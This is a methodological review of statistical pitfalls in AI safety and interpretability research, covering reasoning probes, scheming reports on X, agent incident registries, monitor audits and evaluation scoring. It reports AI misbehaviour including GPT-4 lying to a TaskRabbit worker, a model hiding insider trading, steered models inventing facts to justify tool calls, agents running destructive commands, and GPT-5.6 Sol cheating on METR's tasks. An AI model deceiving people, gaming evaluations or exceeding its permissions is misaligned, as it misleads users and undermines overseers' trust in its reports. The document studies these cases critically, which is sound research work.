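Cui and Ye's account of what comes before the change is less secure, because they averaged the results over the 25 orders. They describe an early phase of exploration in which the probability is spread about evenly over the options. The average could look like this even with no exploration in any run. If the model preferred whichever option came first in the early passes, it would put nearly all the probability on one option in each run, but the average over random orders would still give 25% to each. They also report that entropy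 starts high and falls, which would rule out this explanation if they calculated the entropy for each run before averaging.

According to Cui and Ye, runs with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the others, and the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises". Their comparison can't support that claim because it is between different runs, often on different questions. A better measure compares the answers before and after the change within the same run. The new answer was correct in 52% of cases. Backtracking therefore raised accuracy in these runs by 52 points if the earlier answer was always wrong, but by only 4 points if the earlier answer was correct in all the other 48%.

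The published breakdown doesn't show which. In it, 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, 22% were the second most similar and 6% were the least similar. These add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a correct answer or the breakdown leaves those cases out. Because the breakdown covers only the three wrong options, the chance level for the most similar one is 33%, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use.

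A rate of 72% is still far above chance, and they take it as evidence that backtracking corrects shallow matches. But they also say that the option most similar to the question usually leads first. If it leads first in 72% of all runs, including those that never change, the abandoned answers only reflect which option tends to lead early. The relevant forward probability is how often the model abandons the most similar wrong option once it leads, and it should be compared with how often the model abandons a correct option once that leads.

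When they replaced the wrong options in the questions with obviously unrelated ones, the probabilities settled sooner. The original questions took 54% more passes, so the easier versions shortened this phase by about 35%, not the 54% they give in their summary. This is good evidence that the difficulty of the options affects how long the model's answer keeps changing. Testing whether backtracking itself helps would require preventing it in some runs, for example by stopping the model before it changes its answer and scoring the answer it held then. Their recordings already contain the data for this comparison.

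### Predicting an action before the reasoning starts

The strongest design in this group includes runs with both outcomes and predicts the outcome from activations recorded earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reasoning model's choice to use a tool, such as a weather service, is already detectable before it writes any reasoning. They recorded activations just before the first reasoning token in runs that ended with a tool call and runs that didn't. They then tested whether a probe, here a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, could predict the outcome of runs it hadn't seen.

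The probe's AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three. These scores are for the best of many layers tried, so they may be slightly high. Nobody selected the runs by their outcome, so the result can't be an artefact of averaging backwards from a tool call.

These activations are computed before any token is randomly sampled. They are the same in every run of a given prompt, so the probe can distinguish between prompts but not between runs of the same prompt that end differently. Suppose half the prompts lead to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%. The best possible probe would then have an AUC of 0.90. Scores above 0.95 imply that the action was more predictable than this from the prompt alone.

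An action can be predictable from the prompt before the model has settled on it. Similarly, you can tell whether the product of two long numbers is even by looking at their last digits, without calculating the product. In one of the two benchmarks, some prompts offer a suitable tool, while others offer none or leave out information the tool needs. A probe that only recognised these types of prompt would predict the action well, even if the model needed its reasoning to settle on that action.

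Matched controls would come from prompts that lead to a tool call in some runs and not in others. No probe could tell such runs apart before the reasoning, so the first point where a probe can would show when the choice arises. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they did apply the probes throughout the reasoning. The scores dropped when the reasoning was about 5% complete, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning matched in a little over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the rest.

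They also steered the models with a vector, the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. Each test used 100 examples not used to build the vector. At the greatest steering strength, adding the vector produced a tool call in 21% to 79% of the examples that originally had none, and subtracting it removed the call in 11% to 58% of those that had one. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, which makes a general disturbance or random variation between runs an unlikely cause of the changes.

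However, the steering doesn't isolate the state before the reasoning, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, can also answer without reasoning. On the benchmark with the varied prompts, adding the vector changed 29% of its choices without reasoning and 62% with reasoning. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, it should not have made the choice easier to change. But reasoning also produced more tokens for the vector to affect, so this comparison isn't decisive either.

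The written reasoning often adapted to the steered choice. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models used as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's 62 added tool calls on that benchmark. In 53 of those 58, the model had supported the call with invented facts, values or intentions. These cases are good evidence that a model's reasoning can rationalise an imposed choice, but they don't show how often it rationalises choices in ordinary runs.

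## Behaviour logs and incident records kept only when something is flagged

Like logs of flagged runs, public records of AI incidents lack a base rate. A user may post a screenshot after an agent deletes the wrong folder, but runs where nothing seemed wrong usually leave no public record.

The expected number of recorded incidents is

I = N · r · q,

where N is the number of runs, r is the rate of the behaviour per run, and q is the probability that someone notices a case and reports it. Suppose a model completes 10 million runs a month and misbehaves in one of every 10,000, and 1% of those cases reach the record. The model then misbehaves 1,000 times, and the record contains 10 incidents. It will contain 20 the next month if N, r or q doubles. It will also contain 20 if people use the model four times as much and it misbehaves half as often per run.

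### Reports of scheming on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Before a case could enter their data, a user had to notice it and post about it, and their software had to find the post and accept it as credible. For their study, therefore,

q = P(noticed) · P(posted | noticed) · P(found | posted) · P(accepted | found).

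The initial dataset contained 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. The paper's abstract describes the remaining 183,420 as "transcripts", but they are posts that might contain evidence, and most did not. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each one from 0 to 9 and gave 895 of them a score of 5 or more. Merging duplicate reports left 698 incidents.

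Not all 698 incidents are cases of scheming, since an incident could count if a model acted against its user's wishes without hiding it. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, so the share of these posts that became incidents rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

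This comparison removes the effect of anything that multiplies both numbers equally, such as growth in the number of people who discuss AI on X. It is good evidence that the rise did not come only from more talk about scheming. The comparison may remove too much, because real incidents also cause discussion.

The remaining factor of about 2.9 could come from N, r or q. If the number of runs, the rate of misbehaviour and the probability of a credible report had each risen by 70%, incidents would have risen 4.9-fold. They would also have risen 4.9-fold if the number of runs had grown sevenfold and the rate of misbehaviour had fallen by 30%.

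Developers released several new agentic models during these months, along with OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. Agents can delete files and send emails, so wider use creates more opportunities for misbehaviour. A deleted folder is also easier to notice and document than a misleading sentence in a chat. The spread of agents could therefore have raised both N and q without any model becoming more inclined to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the rise in daily incidents was highly significant (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²), but the test only rules out chance variation in the counts.

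Errors by the scoring model are less likely to explain the rise. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That test is too small to measure a very low error rate, and even a low rate could produce many false reports because almost every post is irrelevant. If the model wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 accepted reports would be false. But at a constant error rate, false reports would have grown only as fast as the posts, from about 31 in the first month to 53 in the last. If we subtract them and ignore duplicates, real incidents rise almost eightfold, from 34 to 266, so the errors would have made the growth look smaller than it was.

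Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but didn't, which their method can't provide. They also say that they can't reliably track changes in propensity, and that greater use of agents or different reporting habits could have produced the rise. Elsewhere they suggest that their data can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less prevalent. This claim is weaker because it concerns N · r rather than r alone, but it still requires q to stay roughly constant.

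### Separating use from harm per use

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix the tendency to report incidents, the scale of use (which they call exposure) and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. They propose estimating these factors separately, and recommend starting with a precise question that defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period.

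Their worked example concerns people in the United States who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event to count is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A similar collection run by the OECD had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Anyone who looked only at the entry counts would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

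Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the totals from usage statistics and figures published by OpenAI:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, total harm grew while the risk per relevant conversation fell. The few individual cases in the OECD's collection amount to about one in a million of the harmful conversations estimated for 2025, so q can be very small.

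The fall in the harmful share is less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes entirely from one company's test results, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. They calculated the second row by multiplying the first by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. After allowing for rough uncertainty in each total, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both grew. They assigned the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

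Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because a stable bias cancels when we compare two periods. In the formula,

I₂ / I₁ = (N₂r₂ / N₁r₁) · (q₂ / q₁),

so if q is 1% in both periods, its value doesn't matter. But the last factor does not cancel if a well-publicised lawsuit prompts more people to report similar cases, or if reporters become used to a kind of failure and stop covering it.

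### A registry of agent failures

The way an event becomes public also affects what kind of event enters a database. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and academic demonstrations. They recorded separately how each event became public and whether it harmed anyone:

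| Route to publication | Records | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm, but that share mostly reflects the mix of sources. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities that had caused no harm, and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 27% even though agents would be no safer.

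A few publishers can have a large effect on the share of records that involve harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved harm. The share would be 31% without the records from one security researcher's website, and 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

The same mixture creates an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Among these 336 records, 8% of those on assistants that respond to a user involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. The other records describe attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and harm occurred in six of the seven on assistants and 30 of the 33 on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full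 registry so that every level of autonomy had the same mixture of sources, the share with harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. The original gap is therefore poor evidence that autonomy is dangerous, though some groups contain too few records to show that it is harmless.

They state that their counts depend on who publishes, and can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, how risky a particular company's products are or how well safeguards work. Successful safeguards rarely generate a report. The counts also don't measure total harm, because a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a single accident.

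Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the reporting of near misses in aviation, which can give early warning of wider problems. The comparison supports collecting such reports but not estimating rates from them. As Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system can't establish total frequencies or a stable trend.

A registry that doesn't record the total number of runs can still reveal kinds of failure that tests leave out. Each of InjecAgent's 1,054 security tests for agents includes an instruction planted by an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands on their own. Developers can use those cases to design new tests without knowing how common such failures are.

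### What a single case can prove

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming depends too heavily on anecdotes. In one of the best known, from the report that accompanied GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) and pretended to be a blind person. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so readers can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

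Summerfield and colleagues compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people took it as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The researcher Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, including the unimpressive ones, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. With the complete record, unlike the anecdotes, researchers could measure how often such combinations occurred and under what conditions.

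One reply is that a single verified case proves a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model hid insider trading from its manager in a simulated company. The study presents the result as "an existence proof" and draws no conclusions about how likely the behaviour is in practice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise call their incidents "real-world proofs of existence".

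The reply is correct, since one real case is enough to refute the claim that r is zero. But one case is very little evidence of how large r is. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, a team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one run in ten, the team is practically certain to see it. A published example is therefore weak evidence of whether a behaviour is rare or common, just as a selected reasoning trace containing "wait" does not show how often changing course helps.

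A case also shows only what happened under its own conditions. The TaskRabbit story shows that GPT-4 could produce the lie with help from a researcher, not that it would have come up with the plan alone. The case must also be real. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard links to shared chats as highly reliable because users can't alter them, but many of their incidents rely on screenshots, which users can edit.

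Summerfield and colleagues also consider the argument that anecdotes are enough when the worry is a worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Only repeated observation can show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake, and they want the same evidence for models. That is reasonable for claims about a model's tendencies, but waiting for such evidence could be unwise if the possible harm is severe. A behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would be expected 100 times in 100 million. One verified case can justify closing a loophole immediately, but deciding how much to spend on preventing further cases requires an estimate of the rate r. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing examples together with how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

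### Auditing the runs that nobody flagged

An operator who keeps all the logs can estimate r by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 100,000 runs, and reviewers find that 400 of the 500 contain real misbehaviour. They then review 1,000 of the other 99,500 runs, chosen at random, and find two more cases. The estimated total is

400 + 99,500 × (2 / 1,000) = 599.

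The base rate is therefore about 0.6%, and the monitor caught about two thirds of the cases.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The exact 95% interval for two in 1,000 runs is 0.024% to 0.72%, or between 24 and 717 missed cases. The total then lies between 424 and 1,117, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from 36% to 94% of the cases. Even if the audit had found none, there could still be up to about 300 missed cases (at 95% confidence). An audit of 10,000 runs that found 20 cases would narrow the range for missed cases to roughly 120 to 310.

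Even this wide range is useful, because it limits how many incidents the monitor could have missed. It also helps the operator tell a change in behaviour from a change in detection. Suppose an improved monitor catches 500 real cases the following month, and another audit again gives an estimated total of about 600. Recorded incidents have risen by 25%, but the model misbehaves about as often as before.

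The reviewers' errors matter more in the audit than among the flagged runs. If they mistakenly see misbehaviour in one out of every 500 runs without any, they will report about two cases in 1,000 even if the monitor has missed nothing. A second reviewer can check those few cases with little effort. Misbehaviour that reviewers fail to recognise is harder to correct for, because those cases are among the 998 runs that they passed.

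Nobody can audit the posts on X in this way, because the unflagged runs are in the private logs of users and AI companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that developers' internal monitoring could supply the base rates, but a developer would have to sample ordinary runs as well as flagged ones.

### Runs that researchers exclude

Researchers can also create a selection effect by removing runs from a complete record. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the estimated time a person would need, not the time the model spends working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

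GPT-5.6 often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and METR normally counts cheating as failure.

To see why the rule matters, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four attempts, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. The table shows its success rate under three rules, next to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as reported by R&D World:

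| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4/10 = 40% | about 11.3 hours |
| Exclude the attempt | 4/6 = 67% | about 71 hours |
| Count as success | 8/10 = 80% | more than 270 hours |

The invented task is too long for the model to complete at least half the time under the first rule, but not under the other two, so those two give a longer estimated horizon.

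Excluding the attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly in them as often as in the others. Its honest success rate would be 40% if it cheated only when it was stuck, because all four attempts would then have failed, and 80% if it cheated on problems it could have solved. The excluded runs contain no evidence of which is true, because the model didn't finish them honestly.

Exclusion also removes more data from the tasks on which the model cheats most. R&D World reports that exclusion eliminated the data for several long tasks, and Transformer describes some of the affected tasks as among the most informative. As a result, the 95% interval around the estimate of 71 hours ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval still does not contain the 11.3 hours obtained under METR's usual rule, because it accounts only for the limited data under the exclusion rule and not for the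 choice of rule.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure lies beyond the range in which METR considers its tests reliable. All three also depend on detecting the cheating, because any attempt in which the model cheated unnoticed would have counted as a success under every rule.

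### Choosing which logs to read

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and other organisations. For large collections of logs, it recommends reading some transcripts before building an automatic scanner, and choosing them either at random or strategically. A strategic sample might include transcripts of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

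An obvious trigger can miss cases. In one of their examples, agents had done unexpectedly badly in a set of cybersecurity tasks, and some transcripts showed them refusing to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others in which the agents used different words or abandoned the task without openly refusing. The researchers replaced the search with a language model that read each whole transcript.

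When a scanner reports only positive detections, Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing some of the transcripts it did not flag to find what it missed. They also recommend validating a sample that covers every category of result, with reviewers who don't know what the scanner decided. They suggest oversampling rare but important categories. If mental health crises make up 5% of conversations, for example, reviewers would read a larger share of those than of the rest.

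Oversampling makes it easier to study rare cases, but it distorts any total calculated from the sample. Suppose reviewers read 200 crisis conversations and 200 others. They find a poor response in 20 of the first group (10%) and two of the second (1%). The sample contains 22 poor responses in 400 conversations, or 5.5%. In the whole collection, the estimated rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%.

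More generally, each reviewed run should be weighted in proportion to 1/π, where π is its probability of selection. In the audit above, reviewers read every flagged run, so each has a weight of 1. They read 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged runs, so each of those has a weight of 99.5. Without the weights, the estimated rate of misbehaviour would be 27% (402 of 1,500 runs), and the estimated share of cases caught by the monitor would be 99.5% (400 of 402). With the weights, the estimates are 0.6% and 67%.

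Reweighting is necessary when combining groups that had different chances of selection. The reviewers can compare poor responses in crisis conversations with those in other conversations without it, because they sampled at random within each group. The share of flagged runs that contain real misbehaviour, 80% in the audit, also needs no correction.

Reweighting works only if every run had a known chance of selection greater than zero. A researcher who picks transcripts because they look interesting can't calculate the weights afterwards, and reweighting can't account for runs the operator deleted before sampling began.

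## Tests that tell an artefact from a real regularity

The seven cases involve five kinds of error, and a test that catches one of them can miss the others. For example, a random audit gives the base rate of misbehaviour, but a rate of 10% could mean that every prompt leads to misbehaviour in 10% of its runs, or that 10% of the prompts lead to it in every run.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | Test that exposes it | What the test costs | What it can miss |
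|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed outcomes behind one mean | Training seeds, steered prompts | Plot every run or prompt; dip test | Up to hundreds of runs per setting | Small clusters, and the reason for the split |
| Misaligned timing | Single neurons, training losses | Compare models on single runs | Many neurons at once, or frequent checkpoints | Steps hidden by noise, and any process left out of the models |
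| Conditioning on the event | Readiness potential, features before "wait", top-activating examples | Matched controls and forward prediction | Records of runs in which nothing happened | Signals too weak to measure in one run |
| Pooling of unlike groups | Changes of plan in reasoning, circuits, incident registries | Compare within groups, to rule out Simpson's paradox | Enough runs in every group | Groups that nobody recorded |
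| Missing unflagged runs | Incident reports, monitored logs | Random audit | Complete logs and reviewers' time | Misbehaviour that reviewers don't recognise |

### Noise and real differences between prompts

If an intervention appears to backfire on 38% of prompts, some of those prompts may only have had an unlucky run. Let τ² be the variance of the true effect across prompts and σ² the noise variance of a single run. If the researcher runs each prompt m times and averages, then

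variance of the per-prompt estimates = τ² + σ²/m.

Suppose the mean effect is 1, τ² is 1, σ² is 9, and both the true effects and the noise are normally distributed. With one run per prompt, the estimates have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Zero is 0.32 standard deviations below the mean, so 38% of prompts appear to have a negative effect. The true effects have a standard deviation of 1, so only 16% of them are negative.

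Running a million more prompts once each would still give a share of 38%. Repeating the same prompts lowers the share to 23% with ten runs each and 17% with a hundred. But a researcher can estimate the true share with far fewer repeats. Two runs of the same prompt have the same true effect and independent noise, so the covariance between first and second runs across prompts equals τ². In the example, this covariance is 1, although each set of runs has a variance of 10.

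A hierarchical model does this calculation for any number of repeats. If yᵢⱼ is the j-th measurement on prompt i, the model is

yᵢⱼ = θᵢ + εᵢⱼ, with θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²) and εᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ²),

where θᵢ is the true effect on that prompt and N(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b. Fitting the model gives μ, τ² and σ² together. The share of prompts with a true negative effect is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ/τ, which is 16% here.

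The model also gives an estimate for each prompt,

μ + B(ȳᵢ − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

and ȳᵢ is the average of that prompt's runs. This is the formula for regression to the mean, with B as the share of the variance that repeats. With one run per prompt, B is 0.1. A prompt that scored −3 has an estimated effect of +0.6, and the chance that its true effect is negative is only 26%.

These estimates are the best guesses for single prompts, but counting the negative ones would understate the share of prompts with a true effect below zero. The estimates are pulled so far towards the mean that fewer than one in a thousand would be negative. Counting negative raw scores would overstate the share, so it has to be calculated from the fitted distribution of true effects.

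Separating τ², the variance between prompts, from σ², the noise between runs of the same prompt, requires repeated runs. With a single run per prompt, a researcher can't distinguish τ² = 1 and σ² = 9 from τ² = 10 and no noise. If the total is fixed at 1,000 runs, using 1,000 different prompts gives the most precise mean but no estimate of τ². When τ² = 1 and σ² = 9, running 500 prompts twice each estimates τ² with a standard error of about 0.45, and running 100 prompts ten times each lowers this to about 0.27.

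The 16% also depends on the true effects following a bell curve. If the true effect were +1.5 on 80% of prompts and −1 on the rest, the mean and variance would both still be 1, but 20% of prompts would move the wrong way. If it were 0 on half the prompts and +2 on the other half, the mean and variance would again be 1, but no prompts would move the wrong way. Telling these possibilities apart requires enough repeats to see the shape of the distribution.

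Treating repeated measurements as independent can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation with 40 cybersecurity tasks and ten attempts at each, or 400 attempts in all. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives its success rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But for estimating its success rate on other tasks of this kind, there are only 40 independent observations, so the standard error is 7.9 points. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found errors of this type in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected them in another 36%. A hierarchical model avoids this error by separating the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts.

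Measuring a logit on a fixed prompt, as in the steering experiments, involves no token sampling. The noise variance σ² is therefore close to zero, and a figure of 38% would need no correction.

The noise returns if the researcher scores a sampled answer instead of a logit. It also returns if each prompt stands for a topic, since a different wording might have given a different effect. In that case, the repeats should be paraphrases. Repetition doesn't reduce the error in gradient-based estimates of patching effects, because that error is the same every time. Zhang and Wang reduce it by adding a term for curvature, which takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient).

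### Data that suggest a pattern and then confirm it

Researchers often notice a pattern while exploring their data and then test it on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). The test is invalid whenever the noise that helped to select the pattern also affects the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers in five leading journals from 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because some distortions are small and some claims don't depend on the distorted results.

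In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people looking at pictures of objects. Participants judged whether the object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers first used all the data to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It apparently identified both the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy.

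The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, because it used the test runs to select voxels even though it trained the classifier without them. Selecting voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis had therefore mixed a real finding with a false one that looked equally good.

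Even a weaker dependence between selection and test can produce false positives. A second demonstration simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. The region was located by comparing A with D, and the same data were then used to compare A with B. The second comparison should have been significant at the 5% level in about five of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. Voxels at the edge of the region had been selected partly because noise had raised their response to A.

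Choosing the best layer of a language model has the same effect. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 30 layers, scores each on the same 100 yes-or-no examples, and reports the best. If no layer contains relevant information and the scores are independent, each score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 30 averages about 60%. On 100 new examples, that probe would score about 50%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are correlated and the inflation would usually be smaller.

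Sample splitting removes the bias that comes from choosing and testing on the same data. The researcher uses one part of the data to choose the layer, feature, threshold or group of prompts, and tests the choice once on the other part. But a smaller test set has less statistical power. If a test on all the data would detect an effect 80% of the time, a test on half of them would detect it about half the time. Researchers who study language models can often avoid this loss by generating new runs for the test, but not if they are analysing a fixed set of incident reports.

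The data also has to be split by the unit the claim is about. If ten runs of each prompt are divided at random, most prompts will have runs in both halves, and consistent quirks of those prompts will appear to replicate. Testing a claim about prompts in general requires new prompts, and testing a claim about a training recipe requires new seeds. Even a correct split can't reveal a bias that both halves share. For example, testing on a held-out half of the Quora questions would have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 responds to the meaning of songs, because both halves came from Quora.

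*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the general claim that using data twice invalidates statistical inference. The paper is right that some reuse is harmless, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept. One might select units by their total response to two conditions, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. With independent noise in A and B,

Cov(A + B, A − B) = Var(A) − Var(B).

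If the noise is equal in both conditions, the covariance is zero and the selection favours neither condition. But if A is averaged over 20 prompts and B over five, B has four times the noise variance. Units with a high total will then tend to be those in which noise has raised B, so B will seem to have the stronger effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two comparisons that look unrelated are not necessarily independent.

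### Shuffling data that change slowly

A permutation test measures how strong a pattern chance alone would produce. Suppose that, over the course of a reasoning trace, a feature's activation is correlated with the probability of the correct answer. The researcher shuffles the activations across positions in the trace, which breaks any link between the two, and recalculates the correlation. After B shuffles,

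p = (1 + number of shuffles with |R_b| ≥ |R|) / (B + 1),

where R is the original correlation and R_b the correlation after shuffle b. This test is exact if the observations are independent. But shuffling also destroys the autocorrelation within each signal, and two slowly drifting signals can rise or fall together for long stretches by accident.

In a long recording of n steps, the correlation between two unrelated signals has a variance of about

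(1/n) · [1 + 2 Σ r₁(s) · r₂(s)],

where r₁(s) and r₂(s) are their autocorrelations s steps apart and the sum runs over all s from 1 upwards. If both are 0.9ˢ, as in the worked example for the readiness potential, the bracket is about 9.5. After shuffling it is about 1. Accidental correlations are therefore about three times as large as the shuffled data suggest, and a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 53% of the time. If either signal has no autocorrelation, the sum is zero and ordinary shuffling works.

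*Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) reports that a permutation test's false-positive rate can be "shockingly different" from the intended one, however long the recording. Random walks, which never return to a stable level, are an extreme case. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies ordinary shuffling to random walks to measure how badly it fails. As a control, it uses the steps of the walks, which are independent and can be shuffled safely. If the signals really are random walks, one remedy is therefore to analyse their changes from one time step to the next instead of their levels.

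A more general remedy is to slide one signal along the other, which breaks their alignment but keeps each signal's internal structure intact. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a permutation test restricted to circular shifts, in which values pushed off one end return at the other. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) slides one signal by every amount from −N to N steps. At a significance level of α, the test rejects independence if the unshifted result is among the top α(N + 1). With N = 99 and α = 5%, the unshifted result must be among the top 5 of 199. This strict rule has half the power of an approximate version that is valid when N is large.

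Shifting one signal in time relative to another is a valid test only if the shifted signal is stationary, and signals in a reasoning trace usually aren't. If a feature becomes more active towards the end of every trace, and the probability of the correct answer also rises towards the end, shifting one of them breaks this shared trend and makes the original alignment look unusually strong. The researcher can instead pair the activations from one trace with the answer probabilities from another, keeping both in their original order, so that the shared trend appears in the swapped pairs too.

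Neuroscientists have used this approach to look for neurons that track action values, the reward an animal expects from each action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* compares each neuron's activity with the values from its own recording session and from sessions on other days. Researchers normally treat a t-value (an effect divided by its standard error) beyond about 2 as significant at the 5% level, but in this comparison the 5% threshold was substantially higher.

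*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reanalysed recordings from rats. Conventional t-tests identified many apparent action-value neurons, while methods that allow for autocorrelation identified substantially fewer. Swapping sessions lowered the proportion somewhat further, but it remained above chance in several brain areas.

Swapping requires many comparable runs, and it misses any relation that has the same timing in all of them, because the swapped pairs then match as well as the real ones. A significant result is evidence that a relation exists, but not of how to interpret it. In the accumulator model of the readiness potential, the signal does determine when the movement happens, so a valid permutation test would correctly reject independence. The test would not show whether the rise before the movement was preparation or a random fluctuation.

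### Random networks as a null model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many voxels, without correcting for the number of tests, that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks should be tested in a similar way, on networks known to have learned nothing.

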